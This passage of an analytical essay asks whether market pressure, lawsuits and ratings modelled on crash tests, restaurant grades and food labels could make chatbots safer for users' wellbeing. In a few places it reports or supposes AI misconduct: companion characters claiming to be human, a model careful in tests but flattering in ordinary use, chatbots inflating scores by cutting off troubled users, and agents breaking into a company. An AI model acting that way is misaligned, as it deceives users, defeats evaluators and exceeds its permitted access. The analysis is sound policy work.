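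But a company buying software uses "safe" to mean that the model follows instructions, protects confidential data and doesn't embarrass the firm. A bank could be satisfied on all these points with a model that encourages lonely people to keep talking, because its employees will hardly ever use it for companionship. Zou found that Claude's users likewise choose it far more often for coding than for companionship.

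Even among businesses, a reputation for safety does not make up for a weaker product. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow for the company. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models and being impressed by one of OpenAI's. Claude's success with businesses could therefore be due mostly to its coding ability and only slightly to its reputation for safety.

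Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, presents safety as part of the company's identity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. An independent trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of its directors. These arrangements make it easier to defend putting safety before profit, but they don't require any particular level of spending on users' wellbeing.

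The filing also describes how safety can hurt a company's business. Claude gained many new users in February and March because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. But in the filing, Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Both can happen because Claude's customers have different concerns. Someone with a $20 subscription may admire a company for defying the government, while a defence supplier may worry that using Claude will endanger its own government contracts.

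Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down both the dangers of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow its development of advanced models unless the whole industry does. Lawyers write these documents to protect a company from angry shareholders, so the risks they list aren't forecasts. Still, a company that expected safety to bring in far more business than it cost would have good reason to tell investors. The safety risks discussed most prominently in the filing are models escaping human control or helping criminals, which are separate from how Claude treats a lonely teenager.

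### Lawsuits and the decline of Character.AI

Lawsuits have probably changed chatbots more than lost customers have. Soon after the Raine family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when a child seems to be planning self-harm. But OpenAI had begun other work before the lawsuit. Its head of safety systems told colleagues in June 2025 about his team's efforts to protect vulnerable users, and GPT-5 was already out when the family sued. The lawsuit seems to have sped up a change that journalists, researchers and OpenAI's own staff were already pushing for.

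Character.AI had much more to lose, since companionship was its whole business. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Kentucky's attorney general later accused it of subjecting children to an "uncontrolled experiment". The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as Phillips notes in *The Ticker Tape*. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. In December, it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

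This collapse has other plausible causes besides the lawsuits. Google had hired Character.AI's founders in 2024, general-purpose assistants had started to offer personalities of their own, and keeping teenagers out removed some of Character.AI's most enthusiastic users. The company lost those users as a direct result of protecting minors, and the prospect of that loss may help explain why it didn't act sooner.

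Legal pressure did not fix the product either. In early November 2026, Phillips asked chatbots on several companion apps whether they were human. A character on Character.AI replied, "Yes, I am," and characters on two smaller apps, Nastia and Kindroid, also claimed to be human. Pi said it was an AI. Admitting to being a machine is presumably one of the easiest safeguards to provide, yet Character.AI's characters still didn't do it reliably after two years of lawsuits. However, a few questions from one academic are not a systematic test, and some users want a character to stay in its role.

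One reason may be that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a companion app is worth $30 million and has a 10% chance of causing harm for which a court would award $500 million. The expected harm is $50 million, but the owners' expected loss is $3 million, so they have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A company as large as OpenAI could pay the whole award, but a verdict of $100 million would cost it about one day's revenue. Lawsuits will therefore influence a large lab mainly if there are many of them, if they damage its reputation, or if a court orders it to change the product.

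State governments can ask for such orders, and they have begun to sue OpenAI. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. California sued in November. Phillips compares one of its allegations to Kentucky's claim about experimenting on the public, but California's suit is not only about wellbeing, because it also concerns a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at another company.

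A company generally has to pay damages only if a court finds that it failed to take reasonable care, so a lab just above that standard gains nothing in court by becoming twice as safe. A lab can also reduce its legal risk by turning risky customers away, as Character.AI did with minors, or by showing a helpline number at the first sign of distress. Neither makes the chatbot better at helping a troubled user. Liability can therefore force companies to change or withdraw the worst products, but it gives the best lab little reason to improve further.

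The eight states' lawsuits may have a more useful effect on marketing, because they target OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT as well as the chatbot's behavior. If courts punish false claims of safety, parents have more reason to believe the claims that remain. But cautious labs may stop talking about safety altogether. A lab that publishes a test anyone can repeat can more easily defend itself against a charge of deception than one that only calls its chatbot safe for teenagers.

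## Ratings that improved quality in other industries

Crash tests for American cars, hygiene grades for restaurants in Los Angeles and warning labels on Chilean food all gave buyers information they couldn't easily gather themselves. In each case, sellers' scores improved. It is harder to establish whether people came to less harm, even for road deaths and food poisoning, which are much easier to count than emotional dependence.

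### Car crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit that crashes new cars and grades them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Car insurers fund it entirely. According to IIHS's *Membership* page, more than 100 companies support it, and together they account for 94% of the country's private car liability premiums. Insurers pay when people get hurt, so they gain nothing from a flattering grade for a dangerous car. IIHS therefore avoids the conflict of interest of a rater that depends on fees from the companies it rates.

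Crash-test ratings rely mostly on instrument measurements. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes the original side test, in which a 1,500 kg barrier hits a stationary car at 50 km/h. Engineers measure how close the car's central pillar ends up to the driver's seat and take several measurements for each of four regions of the dummy's body. Each region receives the lowest grade among its measurements, so a good result can't offset a dangerous one. A demerit system then combines the grades for the structure and the four regions into one. A chatbot rater could use the same worst-result rule, since an average over a hundred conversations can hide the one in which the model helped someone plan a suicide.

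Buyers say they care about safety. *Consumer survey about vehicle choice* (McCartt and Wells, 2010) found that 86% of 928 American drivers called it a very important consideration, and more than three quarters had seen safety ratings or information. Some evidence suggests that buyers also act on this concern. In May 2013, IIHS gave the Subaru Forester, a small SUV, its highest award and rated the Jeep Patriot poor in a new test. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) describes a later survey of managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships. Dealers reported that Forester sales had risen by 14% and Patriot sales had fallen by 2%, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*. But IIHS collected these figures about its own ratings, and the Forester may have been gaining customers anyway.

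A better method uses the yearly changes in IIHS's award requirements. A car can gain or lose an award even if its crash results stay the same, so a change in sales at that point is probably due to the award. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, apply this method to car sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019. They focus mainly on weight, which IIHS grades ignore. A heavier car protects its own occupants better but puts everyone else in more danger. Duong and Scott estimate that if the grades included weight, buyers would choose cars 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds that the average car on the road gained. Their results suggest that a more complete rating can do more harm than a partial one when protecting one buyer endangers other people.

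### The small-overlap test

By 2012 nearly every new car did well in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars were small-overlap crashes, in which only a front corner hits another car, a tree or a pole. Such an impact often misses the main frame, so the passenger compartment has to absorb much of the energy. IIHS introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. It chose that side because many cars have no front passenger.

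At first, only about 10% of the cars earned a good grade and 40% were poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles within four years, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good grade. Porsche's engineers said they had added 110 pounds to one SUV specifically for this test, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*.

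In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs with good grades on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. On that test, one would have earned a good grade, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The Toyota RAV4 did worst. Its passenger side caved in up to 13 inches further than its driver's side had, and its door came open.

Buyers could not see this. Even after engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Forester looked symmetrical, but its passenger side would have earned only a marginal grade. Forester dealers had reported a 14% rise in sales after the car's award three years earlier.

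This was a mild form of gaming. A buyer would reasonably take a good grade to mean that the car protected people in small-overlap crashes, but some manufacturers had earned it without giving the front passenger similar protection. Drivers were still safer, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars sooner. The episode fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort goes to whatever the test measures. However, the 2016 check compared only the two sides of the same cars, so it can't show that passengers were worse off than before 2012.

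When IIHS ran its older frontal test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, both did well enough for a good grade. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, explained that manufacturers also sell many models in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash the right-hand side. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to make both sides equally strong. Several chatbot raters with different tests could protect users in the same way, because a weakness that doesn't show up in one test may lower a lab's score on another.

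IIHS began grading passenger-side protection in October 2017 and required at least an acceptable grade for its 2018 top award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that the first midsize cars graded did much better than the SUVs had, and that none had a poor or marginal structure. Midsize cars and SUVs aren't directly comparable, but Mueller believed some manufacturers had acted on the previous year's warning. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good grade on both sides.

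IIHS took five years to close the gap, and did so only because it looked for what its grade didn't measure. It has kept looking, and in 2022 it launched a new version of its original frontal test with a second dummy in the back seat.

A good grade also becomes less useful as a differentiator as more products earn it. About half of all vehicles were rated marginal or poor when the ratings began in 1995, but virtually all have earned a good grade in the original test since the 2013 model year, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. A manufacturer that improves early can advertise its grade for a few years until its competitors catch up, and then it needs a harder test to stand out again. If chatbot ratings worked as well as crash tests, a lab could expect good ratings to win it customers only temporarily.

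### From crash grades to deaths

IIHS has compared its small-overlap grades with what happened in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. A driver in a car with a good grade was 12% less likely to die than one in a car with a poor grade. The reduction was 11% for an acceptable grade and 5% for a marginal one. The crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so IIHS had to include all frontal crashes, and the effect in small-overlap crashes is probably larger.

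But careful drivers may choose cars with better grades, which could produce such a difference by itself. Suppose that the car makes no difference, and that careful drivers die in 4 of every 1,000 frontal crashes and reckless drivers in 6, because they crash at higher speeds. If careful drivers account for 60% of the crashes in well-graded cars and 40% in the others, the death rates are 4.8 and 5.2 per 1,000, and the well-graded cars look 8% safer. IIHS adjusted for the type and weight of the vehicle and for drivers' demographics, but drivers with the same demographics can still differ in how carefully they drive.

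Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the car on deaths from the effect of the driver. Two cars with almost identical crash measurements can receive different grades if they fall on either side of a cutoff. These cars should protect people about equally well, so a sudden difference in deaths at the cutoff must come from who buys them. Liu and colleagues estimate this difference and remove it to isolate the effect of the car. They found that safer drivers' choices of car distort the results of earlier studies, including some of the best ones.

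They then used their estimates to simulate the effect of showing buyers an exact safety score instead of a coarse grade. In the simulation, buyers chose different cars and deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States. Manufacturers might do less to improve safety without a threshold to reach, but Liu and colleagues conclude that this effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit. The simulation assumes that buyers would understand the score, but it supports the view that a rater that doesn't need sellers' permission has little reason to use coarse grades.

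### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a television station in Los Angeles showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county's health department already inspected restaurants about twice a year, but customers didn't see the results. Within a month the county passed a law to change that, and from January 1998 inspectors gave every restaurant a card with its result. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. If a restaurant scored below 70, its card showed the score instead of a letter. Inspectors took off points for problems such as food at the wrong temperature (5 points) and evidence of cockroaches (3 points). Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card in the window, while others let them choose.

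Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) examines every inspection from 1996 to 1998 and tax records of restaurants' revenue. The average score rose from about 75 to 90, but more than half of that increase came from changes in how inspectors counted points. The paper attributes 4.4 points, or about 5%, to the compulsory cards.

Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, an A raised revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. A restaurant with a B gained 0.7%, and one with a C lost 1%. By the end of 1998, about 70% of restaurants scored above 90.

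Scores may have risen only because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness. These fell by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, which suggested that hygiene had improved. Nearly 30 places around the world have introduced restaurant grades since the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the health result in 61% of the debates it identified.

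Ho and colleagues had accepted the result and were using it to plan a trial in Seattle. When they collected more years of data, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades appeared. Cases peaked in 1994–95 and then fell across the region as egg producers tightened their practices. In 1998, the first year of the grades, reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

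Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if these had introduced grades in 1998. It produced a similar "effect", although none of those counties had changed its policy. When they compared Los Angeles with these counties and corrected a fault in the original statistical model, the effect disappeared. A modest benefit is still within their margin of error, but their results give little reason to be confident of one.

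In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirm that the fall in Los Angeles hospital admissions is clear only in comparison with central and northern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but it can't explain why salmonella was already falling in Los Angeles and Orange County before the grades existed, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

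Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But without the fall in illness, there is much less reason to believe that scores rose because food became cleaner and not just because inspectors became more lenient. The Los Angeles grades are therefore good evidence that buyers respond to a simple grade and that sellers respond to buyers, but weak evidence that grading made anyone healthier.

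Later work in San Francisco supports the first part. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the city and the restaurant review site Yelp, found that showing hygiene scores on the site reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert about the worst of them reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second one.

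### Warning labels on food in Chile

Chile used a law rather than a conventional outside rater. Since June 2016, manufacturers have had to put a warning on the front of any packaged food that exceeds a set concentration of sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. A laboratory can check both amounts, and shoppers see the warning as they reach for the packet.

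Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, followed the breakfast cereal purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile. Sales of cereals with a warning label fell by 26% relative to those without one. This relative figure overstates the change in any one product's sales. For example, if two cereals each sold 100 boxes and 15 buyers switched from one to the other, sales would be 85 and 115, a relative fall of 26%.

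The warnings reduced sales most when they surprised shoppers. Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people in Argentina, where cereals carried no such warnings, to guess each cereal's calorie content. Cereals that people wrongly believed to be low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to unlabelled ones. For cereals that everyone knew to be fattening, the drop was small and faded within six months.

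Manufacturers changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had fallen below it by 2018, eight of them ending up right at the limit. Of the 27 above the sugar limit, nine fell below it, six of them ending up between 20 and 22.5 grams. The theory of pass marks predicts this bunching. It differs from gaming because a cereal with 22 grams of sugar contains less than one with 28. Average sugar content fell by 11.5% and calories by 2.8%. But the warnings cover only four quantities, and shoppers can't learn from them what replaced the sugar.

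Much of the benefit came from these new recipes. In Barahona and colleagues' model of the market, the warnings were worth 1.8% of what people spent on cereal. The figure would have been 1.1% if manufacturers had left their recipes and prices alone. A regulator who wants to improve recipes as well as inform shoppers should set a stricter limit than the one that makes the warnings most informative. In the model, the stricter limit cuts sugar intake by an additional 38%.

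The evidence on sales and recipes is strong, because Barahona and colleagues could compare labelled and unlabelled cereals in the same shops before and after the law. Some of the effect may come from other parts of the law, which banned labelled foods from schools and from advertising aimed at children. People also had mistaken ideas about cereal, which made it a favourable case for labels. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all foods, Chileans' sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%. Bunching just below the label thresholds was much weaker in some categories than in others, probably because some recipes are harder to change. Neither study measures whether fewer people became obese.

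### Comparison with chatbots

All three systems measure something an inspector can observe. Raters can also compare their scores with records of real harm. Police record road deaths, laboratories report salmonella, and an affiliate of IIHS collects claims for each car model from insurers with over 85% of the market. Nobody outside the labs has similar records for chatbots. Even with good data on salmonella, nearly fifteen years passed before anyone re-examined the evidence for the best-known result about restaurant grades. A claim that a rating had made chatbot users less dependent would be much harder to test.

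Crash tests are also easier to repeat. Engineers can read the same number off the same instrument, whereas deciding whether a reply encourages a delusion takes human judgement or another AI model. Restaurant grades have a similar problem, and Ho concluded in earlier work that New York's inspectors differ so much that the city's grades are unreliable. Cars also change slowly, and the Forester's marginal result still applied to its 2018 model. OpenAI greatly changed GPT-5's score on difficult mental-health conversations in about two months, so a chatbot's grade could be out of date before most parents heard of it. But a conversation costs far less than a wrecked car, and a rater can repeat its tests every week without warning, which no health department could afford to do in restaurants.

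Restaurant customers and Chilean shoppers saw the grade when they were choosing. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent would be a grade next to the app store's download button. A grade on a rater's own website would mainly reach people who were already worried. Ratings can work without a label on the product, as they did for cars, but people research a car for weeks and may install a free chatbot in a minute.

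The Chilean results also suggest that poor grades would have the most effect when parents trust the product. A poor grade might change many parents' minds about an assistant they trust with homework, but few about a companion app, which many probably already suspect is bad for their child.

Labs may find some parts of wellbeing safety much easier to improve than others. Barahona and colleagues conclude that food labels work better when manufacturers can change a recipe without spoiling its taste. Similarly, crisis handling is easier to improve than sycophancy, because users notice the change of tone when a model becomes less sycophantic. A lab rated on both would probably improve crisis handling first, much as car makers started with the driver's side, though for a different reason.

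The funder may be the hardest feature of these ratings to copy. Los Angeles County and the Chilean state answer to voters for public health, and car insurers lose money in every serious crash. Health insurers pay when a user goes to hospital with psychosis, but they usually can't tell whether a chatbot contributed, and they pay nothing when someone slowly loses touch with friends. Common Sense Media has set up an institute that will "crash-test AI chatbots", but its backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026). Companies that insure AI labs against lawsuits would have incentives closer to those of car insurers, but they would still care mainly about harms that someone can prove in court. They would therefore have much more reason to fund tests of crisis handling than research on dependence.

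## Ratings that were gamed or captured

American crash tests have three advantages: the insurers who fund them lose money when people get hurt, a car can seldom pass without a stronger frame, and the testers collect the data themselves. Other ratings have lacked at least one of these. Several misled buyers for years, and one seems to have harmed the patients it was supposed to help.

### Raters paid by sellers

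Credit rating agencies grade how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made them easy to share, the agencies began charging borrowers instead (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Being paid by the borrowers they graded gave the agencies the conflict of interest that Bolton and colleagues later modelled.

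Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies did worst at rating securities built from bundles of mortgages. A bank selling such a security could choose which agency rated it, because no agency could rate it without the bank's information. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

Those downgrades don't prove that the agencies were lenient on purpose, since many forecasters failed to foresee the fall in house prices. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that come closer to proving it. One found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, so the agency had better information than its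 published ratings contained. The other compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake, as the theory predicts.

Regulators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, long a distant third behind Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how S&P and Moody's behaved under more and less competition.

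Where Fitch's market share grew, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less correlated with the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, compared with 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

Companies can't have produced this result by shopping for the best rating, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every American corporate bond whether or not the borrower pays for the rating. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that made a reputation for honesty worth protecting, as in Klein and Leffler's model.

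Later research casts doubt on this. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave government debt higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research in which competition made stock analysts better. Investors indirectly pay those analysts, so who pays raters may matter more than the number of competitors.

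Even people who use ratings don't always want them to be accurate. An investor who already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it. Ratings quality therefore has "surprisingly few friends", a phrase quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. Similarly, a school district that has just bought a chatbot for 10,000 pupils might not want it to receive a failing grade.

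### Seals that attract the wrong firms

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to display beside their registration forms, for up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay used it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than others, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to check for spyware.

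Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. A seal gives buyers good news only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, so seeing it should have made users trust a site slightly less. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

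A disreputable site has more to gain from a trust badge than a reputable one like eBay does, and TRUSTe made its badge easy to get by relying largely on what sites said about themselves. A test email address given to one certified site received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it had not required any member to make changes in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

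The seal seems to have got worse with time. None of the 28 sites certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified by January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. But it fits the idea that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and worse firms could then buy the seal to benefit from it.

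TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Edelman also served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and he measured spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict. This reasonably defends TRUSTe's honesty but does little to defend the seal, since most users probably took it to mean that a site was generally safe.

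A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local business association. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to be sure that sites with its seal were better than others. Its checks were slow, and it eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe also skipped some of the checks it had promised. In a case announced in November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013 to carry out the yearly review its website promised. TRUSTe said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

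TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. Consumer groups called this far too low to deter anyone. The FTC replied that the amount was a significant portion of what clients had paid for those reviews, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. A penalty of that size recovers some of the money saved by skipping reviews but adds little beyond that, so a rater that expects to be caught only some of the time could still profit. The final order (FTC, 2015) also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

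A wellbeing seal could attract the wrong firms in the same way. A firm whose companion app worries parents would gain more from the seal than the maker of a well-known assistant would. If the firm could qualify by filling in a questionnaire, it would probably be among the first to apply.

### Figures that sellers report themselves

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Independent inspectors supply one part of the rating. In the years researchers studied, the homes themselves reported the other two parts, on staffing and quality of care. The inspectors' part is hard to improve because only the best 10% of homes in each state can get five stars for it. The self-reported parts can then raise or lower the overall rating.

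A nursing home's star rating is worth a lot of money. After Medicare introduced the ratings, one-star homes lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%, according to research that Brookings (2016) cites. The Gabelli School of Business gives the example of a home that went from three stars to five and raised its daily profit per patient from $10.79 to $19.80.

In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) looked for inflated star ratings among 1,219 Californian nursing homes from 2009 to 2013, using the homes' ratings, finances and patients' complaints. According to NIHCM, a health research foundation, they first built a statistical model of the ratings of homes that showed no sign of inflation. They then used the model to predict the highest rating that each remaining home could plausibly deserve, and flagged any home that had scored higher.

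Chief Healthcare Executive reports that, by this method, between 6% and 8.5% of the homes had inflated their figures. Larger and for-profit homes were more likely to have done so, according to UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*. The model can't prove that any particular home lied, since unexpectedly good figures may be accurate. It would also miss homes that exaggerated only a little. Medicare has since started taking staffing figures from payroll records, which are harder to falsify.

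Apple's privacy labels have a similar weakness. Since December 2020, app developers have had to list the data their apps collect, and Apple shows the list on each app's download page. Computer scientists in Germany recorded what 1,687 apps sent over the internet and found that at least 276 sent data that their labels didn't list. Some developers may have made honest mistakes because they didn't know what the advertising code in their apps was sending. If nobody checked a wellbeing grade, showing it on the download page would only spread its errors.

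Self-reporting could also punish honest labs. Suppose two chatbots have the same share of users who are growing dependent on them. One lab looks carefully and reports 2%, while the other uses a narrow definition and reports 0.5%. Parents would choose the second lab's chatbot, and the first lab would learn to look less carefully.

### Passing without the quality

ENERGY STAR is an American government label for appliances that use little energy. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the label by inventing four manufacturers and 20 products. Officials gave the label to 15 of the products, rejected two, and hadn't answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

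The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a "room air cleaner", shown on the invented company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. They questioned the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than anything on their list, but accepted an email saying the figure was right. Real companies then tried to order products from the fake firms.

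Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent body. Officials checked with the independent body for a fan and a light bulb, and rejected both. They approved the air cleaner on the company's word. The fourth product never got an answer. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that requiring an independent test does little good unless someone confirms that it took place.

GAO showed that cheating was easy, but it didn't show that cheating was common. It also didn't examine the checks on products already on sale, which sometimes include competitors testing one another's appliances. After such tests led to complaints, the Department of Energy challenged how LG measured the energy use of some refrigerators and later ordered it to remove the ENERGY STAR label from them. AI labs could test one another's chatbots much more cheaply. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements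 and Enforcement* describes how ENERGY STAR moved to tighten its certification after GAO's investigation. The government planned to have independent laboratories test most kinds of product before they could carry the label.

Volkswagen wrote software that recognised when its diesel cars were in a laboratory emissions test, using signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

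Regulators had tested these cars for years without noticing the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by fitting portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and driving them on ordinary roads, which the Volkswagens' software didn't recognise as a test. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it.

Drivers notice a car's power and fuel consumption but can't see nitrogen oxides, so Volkswagen could please its customers by cheating on emissions. An AI lab could do the same with a model that was careful in tests but flattered users in ordinary use.

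### Choosing easier cases

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses, and can improve the published rate by turning that patient away.

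Suppose a hospital has 1,000 heart patients. Surgery carries a 1% risk of death for 800 of them and a 10% risk for the other 200, who are frailer, but the risk adjustment doesn't account for the difference. If the hospital operates on everyone, 28 patients die, a rate of 2.8%. If it refuses 100 of the frail patients, 18 of the remaining 900 die, and the rate falls to 2%. But if a fifth of the refused patients die without the operation, total deaths rise to 38.

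In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this pattern among all elderly Medicare patients in the United States who had a heart attack or bypass surgery between 1987 and 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They estimated how ill patients had been beforehand from hospital spending on them in the previous year.

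After the report cards appeared, this measure of illness fell by about 4–5% among bypass patients in the two states, relative to other states. It didn't fall among heart-attack patients, so the population hadn't become healthier. Heart-attack patients became slightly more likely to have bypass surgery, but only if they were less ill. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

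Patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack did worse. The share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a percentage point, from 5.5%. Their death rate also rose in one version of the analysis, but not clearly in the other. Healthier patients benefited only slightly, and hospital spending went up.

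Among patients who had the operation, the death rate in the following year fell by about one percentage point, so looking only at them would have suggested that the report cards helped. Earlier studies had credited the report cards with better surgery. Dranove and colleagues found the harm because they followed everyone who had had a heart attack, including people no surgeon would accept.

One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. The data cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues accept that the long-run effects could be good, for instance if poor surgeons improve or leave. But they conclude that the report cards left patients worse off in the short run.

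A chatbot could likewise improve its score by turning away troubled users. If a rater counts only harmful replies, a model that ends the conversation at the first mention of self-harm and displays a helpline number will score perfectly. Some users will call the number, but others will give up or move to a less careful app. A rater would have to follow everyone who raised the subject, including those who left, to learn whether the higher-scoring chatbot had protected more people.

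### Repairing an audit market

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. As safeguards, an auditor could check the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

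Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 factories, of which they randomly assigned about half to the new rules:

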